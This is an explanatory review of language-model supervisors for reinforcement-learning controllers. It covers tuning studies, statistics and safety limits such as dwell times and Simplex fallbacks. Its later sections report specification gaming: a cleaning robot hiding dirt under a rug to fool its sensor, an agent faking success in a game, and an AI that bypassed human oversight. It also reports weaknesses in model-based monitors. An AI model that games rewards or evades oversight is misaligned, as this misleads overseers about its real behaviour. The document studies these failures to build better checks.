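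One training run by Fang and colleagues shows how a supervisor might use such evidence. The supervisor tightened five settings at once, and accuracy on the validation questions fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It then diagnosed the updates as too cautious and loosened five settings, after which accuracy rose to 83.0%. Memorised defaults alone don't explain that reversal, though random changes could also have produced one. Fang and colleagues also report that 11 of 13 changes improved validation accuracy. But those changes come from the best sequence for each task, which the search picked for its validation accuracy, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

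On a different task, a newer model gained nothing detectable from detailed feedback. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) had Claude Opus 5 edit the settings of a small program that predicts how well protein variants work. The settings covered the program's features, its training recipe and the rule for choosing which variants to measure next. Each run started with 96 measurements and added 96 in each of six rounds. The data came from existing experiments (assays) on 36 proteins.

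The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and true rankings, on a stretched scale called Fisher's z.

| Full system compared with | Difference in z | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits of similar size | −0.008 | −0.034 to 0.018 |
| One recommendation in the first round | −0.011 | −0.028 to 0.007 |
| A single score instead of a full report | +0.0006 | not given in the main results |

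The edits themselves could be useful. When the program chose its measurements at random and Opus 5 edited only the other settings, z rose by 0.043 compared with leaving the settings alone, equivalent to raising the correlation from about 0.54 to 0.57. Zeng and Luo did not test a one-time recommendation in that arrangement, so repeated feedback may have contributed to the gain.

The full system also did better than random edits at finding the best variants, with a recovery score of 0.391 against 0.359. But a single recommendation scored 0.390, so the later rounds of feedback don't seem to explain the gain. These results don't prove that feedback is useless, because the confidence interval for random edits is too wide to show equivalence, which Zeng and Luo had defined in advance as a difference in z of less than 0.02.

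Recent studies conflict on whether language models reliably adapt to experimental feedback, and *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as open. The paper's system for finding gene hits avoids relying on this ability. A language model chooses the first 300 genes, and a network trained on 1,349 earlier experiments chooses the next 700. The combination outperformed the network alone and the language models alone. In one example, the network's fourth batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits when the network had the earlier results and 7 when it didn't.

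### What carries over to controllers

None of these tasks involves supervising a numerical controller, so their effect sizes don't apply to that task. A few hundred results give little information about 18,000 genes, while a few measurements may be enough to identify a learning rate that is ten times too high. LLMZero is a closer match because its settings and diagnostics resemble those of PPO, but its agent starts with a language model's knowledge, while the robot arm's controller starts with none.

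Good results don't show that a language model used its feedback, and this warning also applies to reinforcement learning. Remembered defaults may be an even bigger factor there, because papers and tutorials recommend so many PPO settings.

Researchers could test whether the supervisor uses its telemetry on the arm by giving the supervisor of an aggressive run the telemetry from a conservative one. If it still cut the learning rate, it would be following the recipe in its prompt. They could also record all the changes from one supervised run and replay them at the same points in a run with another seed. If the replay did equally well, telemetry from the second run was unnecessary.

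Fang and colleagues took the sequence of settings that LLMZero had found for music theory and applied it unchanged to three other subjects. The reused sequence scored 58.3% on general science and 41.3% on chemistry, compared with 58.5% and 40.5% for the full system. On biomedical questions it scored 36.2%, compared with 42.6%. Adapting to the task therefore made a clear difference on one of the three subjects.

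### What to compare a supervisor with

Even a supervisor that uses its telemetry may not be worth having if a simpler method performs as well. Six comparisons would cover the main alternatives.

| Comparator | What it would mean if it did as well |
|---|---|
| Well-chosen fixed settings | The run didn't need changes |
| Random changes within the same limits | Trying different settings was enough |
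| A handwritten rule | A few lines of code could handle the faults |
| Bayesian optimization | A statistical model could learn enough from the results |
| Population-based training | Parallel trial and error was enough |
| A small trained network | Practice on similar runs could replace general knowledge |

Rao and Advani compared the arm's supervisor only with fixed settings. The satellite study added rules and a small network as baselines, and the study of reward scheduling on six robots added random choices.

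A fair comparison also gives each method the same amount of computing. Over a whole run, the test attempts that inform the arm supervisor's decisions could take up to 1.4 million time steps, on top of the million steps of training. A simpler method could use those extra steps to train a second controller with different settings and keep the better one.

### Tuning between complete runs

There are more of these comparisons for language models that tune between runs, so that each set of settings gets a complete run. *Large Language Model Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Liu, Gao and Li, 2024) tested an early example, AgentHPO, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 12 machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images and predicting house prices. None of the tasks was reinforcement learning. The language model had ten trials per task and received the results of all its earlier trials.

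| Language model | Lead over random search, first trial | Lead over random search, best of ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.81% | 3.83% |
| GPT-4 | 61.29% | 6.66% |

The lead was largest on the first trial, before the language model had received any results, so that initial lead must have come from prior knowledge. It may have shrunk afterward because random search improves quickly with more attempts. These figures therefore don't show how much the feedback added.

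GPT-4's ten trials also did 1.52% better on average than the best of 100 random trials, which would greatly reduce the computing needed. Liu and colleagues call the best random score the best human result, but no people took part. They reason that 100 random trials are almost certain to include one of the best 5% of settings, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 0.994. An expert might need far fewer trials. Liu and colleagues leave comparisons with more advanced automatic tuners to future work.

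In *GA-Agent* (Narimani and Emami, 2026), a language model adjusts an optimizer rather than a learning agent. The optimizer is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates so far. It tunes PID controllers for eight simulated systems, including a motor and an underwater vehicle. After each complete search, the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, may change the size of the search, its range and the weights on the goals. Every controller has four performance targets.

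GA-Agent, the version with a language model, met all the targets in every run, while the genetic algorithm with fixed settings met 81.3%. But GA-Agent could make up to 12 attempts, stopping once it met every target, and the fixed version had only one. On the motor, the fixed version's score varied widely between seeds, so restarting it with a new seed might have helped. Narimani and Emami didn't test repeated attempts with fixed or random settings.

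The language model was compared with a second genetic algorithm that tuned the first one. For this test, the language model also received a description of each system.

| Method | Targets met | Average number of candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| Second genetic algorithm | 96.3% | 1,813 |
| Language model, starting from preset settings | 96.9% | 1,550 |
| Language model, choosing the first settings too | 95.0% | 1,147 |

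These percentages correspond to 154, 155 and 152 targets out of 160, given eight systems, five runs each and four targets per run. The methods were about equally successful, but the language model needed 15% to 37% fewer candidates. Narimani and Emami emphasise 10- to 100-fold reductions, which they found only on individual systems.

Describing the system to the language model didn't clearly help. The version that met every target received only numerical results, and on the motor it did much better and more consistently than the version that received the description. That is some evidence that the language model used its feedback, but random changes might also have succeeded.

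*Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, does tune reinforcement-learning controllers. It uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to redesign the task, including the measurements, actions and reward, and then to choose the learning algorithm, network and hyperparameters. Each stage lasts three to five rounds of training, and the system keeps the best version.

Redesigning the task improved performance in 83% of cases, and the tuning stage brought a further gain in 67%. On a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO, for example, tuning raised the score from 3,385 to 3,832. The headline gain of 55% comes from redesign, not tuning, and its size is doubtful. It is measured against a baseline of 3,853.8, but Wei and colleagues list 4,822.9 for the same robot and algorithm elsewhere in the paper, which would reduce the gain to 24%.

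Some of these gains may come from keeping the best of several attempts. If the changes had no effect and the scores differed only by chance, the best of five new runs would still beat one earlier run five times out of six, or 83% of the time, the same share that Wei and colleagues report for redesign. For tuning, the best of five more runs would beat the best of the previous six 5 times out of 11, or 45% of the time. Some individual gains look too large to explain this way, but only a comparison with random changes could show how much the language model contributed.

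The baseline for Agent² was mostly a software library's default settings, some of which were poor. On a simulated humanoid, one algorithm scored 547.8 with that library's defaults and 5,189.5 in another library. Agent² scored 5,425.5, almost ten times the first score but only 4.5% above the second.

### What supervision costs

The language-model calls can be very cheap. GA-Agent's calls cost about a fifth of a cent per run. LLMZero's calls cost $48 in total for its four tasks, while training took at least 4,159 GPU-hours per task, so the calls added less than a third of a cent per GPU-hour.

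The price depends heavily on the system's design. LLMZero sends a short, structured prompt for each decision. Fang and colleagues also tested a general-purpose agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, which planned its own work and kept the whole conversation in its prompt. Its calls cost $3,545, 73 times as much as LLMZero's, for far less training. It used at most 709 GPU-hours per task, so its calls cost at least $1.25 per GPU-hour.

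The larger computing load comes from the training needed to test the supervisor's proposals. LLMZero makes up to 16 attempts per task, and its language model stopped 62.1% of them early. Fang and colleagues estimate that this saved 40% to 60% of the GPU time. Using a broadly similar amount of computing, LLMZero beat both random search and grid search, which tries fixed combinations of settings, on all four tasks. On chemistry, its lead over random search was only 1.1 percentage points.

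Random search and grid search kept the settings fixed during each run, so the comparison doesn't test random mid-run changes. Fang and colleagues left out population-based training because even eight parallel runs would have needed 256 GPUs at once. That is a reasonable concern when training language models, but it wouldn't apply to a controller as small as the robot arm's.

### What three seeds can show

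Many of these experiments are small, and reinforcement-learning results vary a lot between seeds. In the satellite study, the average data rate was 330.7 ± 42.1 Mbps with fixed reward weights and 192.4 ± 71.8 Mbps with weights from the language model. Each average comes from only three seeds, so even a difference of 138.3 Mbps is not decisive.

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that their spreads are equal. It divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the experiment were repeated:

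standard error = √( 42.1² / 3 + 71.8² / 3 ) = 48.1

t = 138.3 / 48.1 = 2.88

The t value needed for significance at the usual 5% level depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data the estimated spreads are based on. With only about 3.2 degrees of freedom here, t would have to exceed roughly 3.07. It falls just short, with a p-value of about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −9 to 286 Mbps, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no harm to a near-total collapse.

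This calculation assumes the ± figures are sample standard deviations, which divide by the number of seeds minus one. If Li divided by the number of seeds instead, t falls to 2.35 and the evidence is even weaker.

The language model probably made the satellite perform worse. The main comparison can't establish this alone, but the model's results were even poorer on unfamiliar traffic, and only its runs had outages. The favourable results are mixed when put to the same test.

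| Comparison | Difference | t | Needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite: small network against fixed weights | 27.2 Mbps | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Arm: supervised against fixed aggressive recipe | 0.643 | 27 | 3.2 |
| Arm: supervised against fixed conservative recipe | 0.292 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Arm: supervised aggressive against healthy recipe | 0.069 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The test confirms that the arm recovered from both bad recipes, but it gives no good evidence that supervision beat the healthy recipe or that the satellite's small network beat fixed weights.

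With three seeds per group and equal spreads, a difference has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant. For a satellite controller with a standard deviation of 42 Mbps, that is about 95 Mbps, or 29% of the data rate with fixed weights. A study this small would usually miss a supervisor's reliable 10% improvement. If it did find a significant gain, it would probably overstate it, because only an unusually large difference could pass the test. With ten seeds per group, the threshold drops to about 0.9 standard deviations.

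Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the reported one. A small ± figure is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

Testing on more tasks also helps. Zeng and Luo mostly used three seeds too, but they averaged them for each assay and compared both methods on the same 36 assays, which let them measure differences in z to within about 0.026. The reward-scheduling study used only six robots, but it benefits from the same approach. The formulas GPT-4o chose beat random formulas on every robot. If the choice made no difference, all six comparisons would favour the same method only about 3% of the time.

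## Limits on what the supervisor may change

A supervisor that beats simpler tuners on average will still sometimes misread its telemetry, so designers limit how much damage a misreading can do. Rao and Advani caution that their limits are not a formal safety guarantee, and each of the limits below prevents some failures but not others.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
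| Absolute range | Extreme values | A bad value inside the range |
| Maximum step | A huge change after one misreading | A series of small changes in the wrong direction |
| Dwell time (minimum time between changes) | New changes before earlier ones take effect | A bad setting, for at least that long |
| Verifier | Malformed or forbidden commands | A permitted change based on a wrong diagnosis |
| Return to the last good setting | A change that made things worse | Damage that has already happened |
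| Simple fallback controller | Dangerous behaviour by the main controller | Safe but poor performance |

A range that must allow for several faults can't be very narrow. The arm's ranges had to suit two opposite recipes, and the verifier let the supervisor raise a collision penalty that was already five times its healthy value. Each range also limits only one setting, so two settings can both be within range and still ruin training in combination.

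Restoring earlier settings removes the cause of a decline but keeps whatever the controller learned under the bad settings. Rao and Advani's rollback instead restores earlier weights and keeps the current settings. After a bad change during training, an engineer may need to restore both, though this can't undo a collision on a physical robot.

### What a small step costs

Suppose each change may at most halve the arm's learning rate. The aggressive recipe starts at 0.003, and the supervisor wants a rate below 0.0002. That takes four changes:

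0.003 → 0.0015 → 0.00075 → 0.000375 → 0.0001875

The supervisor makes 24 decisions in a million training steps, so the fourth change comes about 125,000 steps after the first, or an eighth of the run. In that time the arm makes more than 1,000 attempts at the target, and if 80% still ended in a collision, it would collide more than 800 times. The collision rate would probably fall as the learning rate came down, but a physical arm might need repairs long before the fourth change. A dwell time of two decisions would double the wait to 250,000 steps.

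A larger step limit makes the repair faster. If each change may divide a setting by at most k, cutting the setting by a factor of R takes ln R / ln k changes, rounded up. Here R is just over 15, so the repair needs three changes with a limit of three and two with a limit of four.

The same delay protects a healthy run from a mistaken supervisor. If the supervisor can only halve the learning rate at each change, it needs four bad decisions in a row to cut a good rate to a sixteenth, and the mistake may show up in the telemetry before the fourth. The hundredfold jump in the satellite's outage weight would have taken seven doublings, which is as many changes as that supervisor made in an entire run.

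A step limit does not prevent oscillation, though. In the radio example, where the better policy changes at an outage weight of 2, a supervisor that can at most double or halve the weight at each step could still alternate between 1.5 and 3.

### From a wrong setting to a wrong command

How much harm can a wrong setting do to a controller in operation? Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, set out a model for answering this in their survey of networked control systems. The supervisor's answer is based on old data and is in effect rounded, since the model's tokens can express only certain values. If a call fails, the previous setting stays in force. Du and Chan then split the answer into two parts:

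setting = ideal setting + error

The error covers whatever the language model got wrong, including hallucinations, which are plausible answers that the data do not support.

As an invented example, take a heater that follows the rule

power = 0.4 kW × (target temperature − room temperature)

and a supervisor that sets the target.

1. Suppose the model's answer is at most 1 degree from the ideal target, and rounding to the nearest half degree adds at most 0.25. The ideal target may also drift by up to 0.75 degrees before a newer answer takes effect. The target in force is then never more than 2 degrees off.
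2. Each degree of error in the target changes the heater's power by 0.4 kW, so the power is off by at most 0.8 kW. In general, the error in the command is at most L times the error in the setting, and here L is 0.4.
3. For each degree the room warms, the heater cuts its power by 0.4 kW and the walls lose, say, another 0.1 kW. An extra 0.8 kW can therefore warm the room by at most 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6 degrees.

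This reasoning needs three assumptions. The command must change by at most L times the change in the setting (Lipschitz continuity). With the ideal setting, a limited disturbance must have a limited effect on the system (input-to-state stability). The language model's error must also have a known bound. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, so their guarantee is weaker.

The third assumption is the weak one. Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem" and say the bound is generally unavailable. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities don't measure its error rate.

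An absolute range can supply the missing bound. If the verifier keeps the target between 19 and 23 degrees, and the ideal target is also in that range, the target can't be more than 4 degrees off, however bad the model's answer is. The room then ends up at most 3.2 degrees from where it should be, which would be uncomfortable.

The calculation suits a heating target because the target enters the command directly. A learning rate affects the arm's joint speeds only through thousands of updates to the weights, so no simple L connects the two. The calculation also doesn't suit a choice between trained controllers, because a slight misjudgement can select a completely different one. Du and Chan list this choice among the supervisor's possible settings, but it needs a different analysis.

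### Switching too quickly between good controllers

A controller is stable if it brings the plant back to its target and keeps it there. Switching between stable controllers can still make the plant unstable, as *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems* (2017) points out.

A room might have one controller for temperature and another for humidity, with both errors starting at 1. In one step, the humidity controller removes both existing errors but creates a new temperature error twice as large as the old humidity error. The temperature controller also removes both, but creates a new humidity error twice as large as the old temperature error.

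| Step | Humidity controller throughout: temperature, humidity error | Switching at every step: temperature, humidity error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

Either controller alone would remove both errors in two steps. But after the first step only the temperature is off, so a supervisor that always tackles the largest error switches to the temperature controller and makes things worse. A dwell time of two steps, meaning the supervisor must keep a controller for at least that long, lets both errors disappear before it can switch. Eslami and Yu (2026) warn in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* that this kind of rule switches too often because it picks whatever looks best at the moment.

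The general argument treats the distance from the target as a kind of energy. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes switching as adding energy, which stable controllers then dissipate if they have enough time. Suppose the energy decays at a rate γ while one controller runs and may jump by a factor ν at each switch. If the time between switches is T, each cycle multiplies the energy by at most

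ν × e^(−γT)

The upper limit on the energy shrinks each cycle if the time between switches, T, is greater than ln ν / γ. With ν at 4 and γ at 0.5 per second, the supervisor has to wait about 2.8 seconds between switches. At 4 seconds, the limit shrinks by 46% per cycle, while at 2 seconds it grows by 47%. The plant might still be stable at 2 seconds, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

Eslami and Yu extend the result to agents that also adjust a controller's settings and respond late. The required time becomes

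T > ln ν / (γ − a − d)

where a grows with how fast the settings change and d with the delay. In the example, if a is 0.1 and d is 0.2, the minimum rises from 2.8 to 6.9 seconds. If a and d together reach 0.5, no dwell time is long enough for the guarantee. A slow language model therefore has to switch less often, and more slowly still if it also adjusts settings in between.

Their result requires a minimum average time between switches, so it allows some quick switches if longer waits offset them. A fixed dwell time is stricter because it applies to every gap. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) shows with a counterexample that a time long enough for stability as a fixed minimum may be too short as an average. An engineer who replaces "at least ten minutes between changes" with "at most six changes an hour"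 therefore needs a new calculation.

Hysteresis also slows switching by requiring a clear advantage before each switch. Suppose one controller takes over when a score rises above +2, and the other when it falls below −2. If the score can change by at most 0.5 per minute, switches are at least eight minutes apart.

These results are harder to apply to a learned controller because engineers would need values for ν and γ, which a neural network doesn't provide. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that their assumptions may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions. During training, a dwell time mainly gives each change time to show its effect. It also keeps a mistake in place for just as long, so it shouldn't delay a rollback or a switch to a fallback controller.

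### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture restricts the controller rather than the supervisor. It pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers have verified as safe, and a decision module switches to the simple one when danger is close. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In Auto GCAS, an automatic system for keeping aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

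*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers this architecture for reinforcement-learning controllers. Its decision module can return control to the learned controller once the system is safe and stable again.

The module has to switch while the fallback can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. A common method adds a margin for movement between checks. Suppose the arm's fallback needs 5 centimetres to stop it, the tip approaches the obstacle at no more than 40 centimetres per second, and the module checks 20 times a second. The tip can move 2 centimetres between checks, so the module should switch to the fallback when the tip is 7 centimetres from the obstacle.

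The arm would then stop in time even if the supervisor picked a reckless policy. This works only if the supervisor can't change the fallback or its switching threshold, and if raising the speed cap doesn't invalidate the assumed speed of 40 centimetres per second.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only while the fallback and the decision module run correctly. The original design protects the plant only against faults in the main controller. It also does not check performance, so an arm that hovers safely but never reaches its target would not trigger the fallback.

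The fallback also determines how much freedom the main controller gets. Engineers can usually prove safety for only some of the states the fallback could handle, so the module often switches to it too early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by using several fallback controllers and combining precomputed safety results to suit current conditions. They tested the design in simulation and on a physical robot. The module's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. One of the protected controllers had learned by imitating examples, so the tests show that Simplex can protect a learned controller, but they didn't involve a language-model supervisor.

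Jäger and colleagues also compare the alternatives. A safety filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible, but near the boundary it may turn on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. Blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother motion, but the commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

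### Other ways to rely on the model less

A designer can restrict more than the values the supervisor may set. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) distinguishes six ways to change how much a system relies on a language model. The examples here apply them to the arm.

| What changes | Example for the arm's supervisor |
|---|---|
| Assignment: who decides | A handwritten rule takes over when collisions exceed 80% |
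| Influence: how much the answer counts | The collision penalty moves only a fifth of the way to the requested value |
| Invocation: when the system asks | The program calls the model only when safe success falls |
| Oversight: whether the system checks first | A copy of the controller tries the change |
| Persistence: how long an answer stays in use | The program withdraws a change if collisions haven't fallen after two tests |
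| Latitude: which options the model has | The learning rate must stay between 0.0001 and 0.003 |

A designer can therefore allow large changes but test each one first, or skip the tests and allow only small changes.

These choices can also depend on how well the model has performed so far. BORA, a system that Samani and Atkeson review, searches for good settings with a statistical optimizer and asks a language model for help when the search stalls. It asks sooner if earlier suggestions worked well. The best values BORA found were up to 67% higher than those found by an optimizer that relied on the language model alone. This suggests that asking the model selectively helps, but the result comes from an optimization task, not from supervising a controller.

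For the arm, a program could let the supervisor take larger steps once the retuned controller had repeatedly outperformed an unchanged copy. Samani and Atkeson also recommend continuing to check some answers after a model is trusted, since any decline in the model would otherwise go undetected.

Checks on the supervisor's changes need testing too. In a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, which Samani and Atkeson use as their main example, GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. Newer models may be much better judges, but a designer who uses a second language model to review the supervisor's changes should first measure the reviewer's error rate.

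### Repeating an action that isn't working

A supervisor may also keep acting on assumptions about the run that no longer match the telemetry. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) call it operational hallucination when an agent keeps taking actions that fit its own reasoning but not the actual state of the task. They detect it by looking for three or more identical tool calls in a row, and do not claim that the agent holds a false belief.

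Yu and colleagues tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as agents that could read and write files and run Python code for up to ten turns. The agents faced two ethical dilemmas, a malicious request and an ordinary calculation, but did not supervise controllers. In one run of the calculation, the agent computed an average profit correctly and then repeated the same calculation until it ran out of turns.

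Yu and colleagues found such loops in 9 of the 28 episodes in which the agents acted without a separate step for ethical reflection. Only one of the nine was in the ordinary task, and three models never looped. This was a pilot study with one episode per model and task, and the rates probably don't carry over to controller supervision. The models' sampling temperature was also set to zero, which may have made exact repetition more likely.

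The arm's supervisor made repetitive changes too, but only after Rao and Advani had removed its decision history. Some of Yu and colleagues' agents looped even though they had their earlier results, so a history may not always prevent repetition. A supervisor that repeatedly concludes that the arm explores too much could lower the entropy coefficient at every decision. The step limit would allow each change, and the range would stop the supervisor only at the lowest permitted value.

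A few lines of code could block a third similar change unless the measurement it was meant to affect had moved after the first two. Yu and colleagues propose a comparable loop detector that forces the agent to stop. Their test on recorded failures covered only the part of their proposal that catches unsafe commands, so they haven't shown how well the loop detector works.

### Do tight limits leave the model anything to do?

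A language-model supervisor adds little when the range it may choose from is narrow enough. If the arm's learning rate had to stay between 0.0002 and 0.0005, the aggressive recipe couldn't use 0.003, and the engineer who chose that range would already have corrected the learning rate without a language model. A supervisor is most useful when nobody knows the good values in advance, and then the range has to be wide. The warehouse robot is a similar case, since its designers had already listed the possible recoveries and handwritten rules worked about as well as the supervisor.

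Limits on how fast the supervisor may change a value are easier to defend, because a maximum step and a dwell time delay the supervisor but still let it reach any value in the range. Restricting the form of the supervisor's answer can even help, as it did when GPT-4o chose a weighting formula for the six robots instead of writing the weights.

The right limits depend mainly on how much harm a mistake could do. In simulation, a wide range and large steps make sense if the program can restore an earlier checkpoint. On a physical plant, the supervisor needs smaller steps or a reliable fallback. Improving the fallback may be the better option, because the controller can have more freedom if it can recover from more states, and nobody has to trust the language model more.

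Rao and Advani used the same limits in all their runs with the robot arm, so their results can't show how much of the recovery depended on those limits. Repeating the aggressive runs with several step limits would show how much a tighter limit hinders recovery.

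## Whether this counts as oversight

Tuning means changing settings to improve a chosen measure, while oversight means detecting and correcting behaviour that people would reject, even when the measure looks good. The arm's supervisor did both when it raised the collision penalty, because safe success counts only attempts without a collision. When a measure leaves out something people care about, tuning can improve the measure without correcting behaviour they would reject.

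### A clean reading from a dirty floor

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example of this conflict. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, where four cells are dirty and one has a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the controller's reward is based on that count. The real goal is to get the dirt into the bin, but the controller receives no reward for doing so.

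| Robot | Sensor reading (maximum 24) | Loads in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule: cover the dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule: take the dirt to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| DQN trained on the sensor reading | 23 | 0 |
| DQN with a penalty for hiding dirt | 23 | 2 |

The hand-written rules ran on 20 random layouts, and the trained controllers ran on one fixed layout. A supervisor that judged them only by the sensor reading would rate the rule that covers the dirt slightly higher, and it couldn't tell the two trained controllers apart. If it raised the learning rate because learning was slow, the robot might learn to hide dirt sooner, and the floor would be no cleaner.

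Osei's remedy charges the controller 2 points each time it covers dirt, and 2 more if it ends an attempt with a load still on board. For this grid, Osei also proves that

rise in the sensor reading = loads in the bin + instances of hiding

because any dirt the sensor no longer detects is in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot. The count of hiding therefore measures the gap between the score and the goal exactly. This works only because Osei knew both ways of hiding dirt in advance.

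Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, which slightly overstates the result. The penalised robot used no rugs, but it finished with one load on board, which is one of the two behaviours the penalty targets, though it may just have run out of time. The other robot's figures are slightly inconsistent, since a reading that starts at 20 and rises by the reported 2 should end at 22, not 23.

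### An agent that gives no reasons

The cleaning robot covered dirt because DQN estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and covering dirt earned a high reward. It didn't need any notion of deceiving people. A controller like this doesn't write down any reasoning for a supervisor to check. It also can't argue, flatter or make promises to talk a supervisor out of a correction. The supervisor of a language-model agent can read the agent's stated reasons, but then has to judge whether they are true.

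A controller can exploit a badly written reward even if it has no language. Osei built the loophole deliberately, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, mostly from research that wasn't looking for it. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it appear to succeed. In another, AI bypassed human oversight on physical manipulation tasks. These anecdotes show that such behaviour happens, but not how often.

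When a controller gives no reasons for its actions, a supervisor has to rely on its behaviour, and can observe more of that by running experiments. A tester could place the cleaning robot beside some dirt, first with the bin one step away and then with the bin far away, and record when the robot reaches for the rug. If the policy is frozen, the tester can run as many of these tests as time allows.

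It also matters whether the supervisor's diagnosis is part of the reward. PPO trains the arm on a reward that doesn't include the diagnosis, and the supervisor makes only 24 decisions in a million steps, so the arm has little chance to learn how to get favorable diagnoses. But a supervisor that keeps whichever settings produce good telemetry can still select a controller that only looks good. If a language model's verdict is the reward, the controller trains directly on that verdict, including any mistakes in it.

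### A judge that valued the cat

Whittingham, in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, used a language model's verdicts as part of the reward. A simulated household robot had to find a piece of fruit. In each episode, a cat was between the robot and the fruit, and the cat died if the robot moved over it. The original reward depended only on reaching the fruit quickly. After training with PPO, the robot found the fruit in 99.0% of 10,000 test episodes, and the cat survived in 37.6%.

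Whittingham then retrained the robot in three stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini received the images from each of the 10,000 episodes and answered whether the robot's actions aligned with human values. The prompt did not mention the cat.
2. A smaller network, called a reward model, learned to predict those yes-or-no answers. Whittingham needed it because PPO trains on about a million episodes. GPT-4o-mini takes 3 to 6 seconds per episode, and judging them all would have cost thousands of dollars, while 10,000 cost $20.
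3. PPO continued training the robot, but the reward was now zero whenever the reward model predicted a "no".

| Version of the robot | Reached the fruit | Spared the cat | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 37.6% | 11.5 |
| After one round of retraining | 89.9% | 93.6% | 20.7 |
| After two rounds | 94.1% | 96.9% | 17.2 |

GPT-4o-mini flagged 6,052 of the 6,240 episodes in which the cat died, and only 12 of the 3,760 in which it survived. In some of the 188 deaths it missed, the model mistook the bloodstain for a spill that the robot was trying to clean up. The answers depended heavily on the question's wording. When Whittingham asked whether the actions "violate" human values instead of whether they "align with" them, almost every answer was negative and the feedback was useless for training.

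The reward model matched GPT-4o-mini's answers 97.6% of the time on episodes it hadn't trained on. A one-line rule that answers "no" whenever the cat is dead would have matched 98.0% of the 10,000 answers. The reward model had probably learned little more than that rule, which a programmer could have written directly. But the programmer would have needed to know that the cat mattered, and GPT-4o-mini supplied that knowledge. This was an easy case, though, because Whittingham designed the scene around one obvious harm.

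GPT-4o-mini oversaw the robot through its reward. It judged the robot's behaviour, and its judgements became part of what PPO maximised. It did not read measurements of the learning process or change any learning rate or reward weight. The original reward had no term for the cat, so a supervisor that could only adjust the bonus for finding the fruit or the penalty for taking too long could not have given the robot a reason to spare the cat.

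### What the claim of oversight depends on

A supervisor that changes only settings can still provide oversight, but the argument for this has six premises.

1. The fault shows in the telemetry.
2. The supervisor recognises it as a fault.
3. A permitted change corrects it.
4. The correction comes in time.
5. The controller doesn't learn to satisfy the changed reward while keeping the fault.
6. Someone checks the supervisor.

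An argument that depends on several premises can be weak even if each one is fairly likely to hold. If each of the first five premises held for 90% of faults, independently of the others, the supervisor would correct only about 59% of faults.

**The fault shows in the telemetry.** The robot-arm experiment supports this well because Rao and Advani kept the definitions of success and collision fixed when the reward weights changed, so the supervisor could not make the results look better just by changing a weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A supervisor that also receives the battery level can spot this.

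But someone has to think to log the battery level. If the telemetry contains only the cleaning robot's sensor reading, even a perfect supervisor can't find the hidden dirt. Recordings of behaviour, like the images that GPT-4o-mini judged, depend less on guessing the right measurement in advance. They are a good addition to the telemetry, though they show only what the camera covers.

GPT-4o-mini objected to 97% of the cat's deaths without any instruction about cats, and a newer model might miss fewer. This is good evidence that language models can apply values nobody listed for them.

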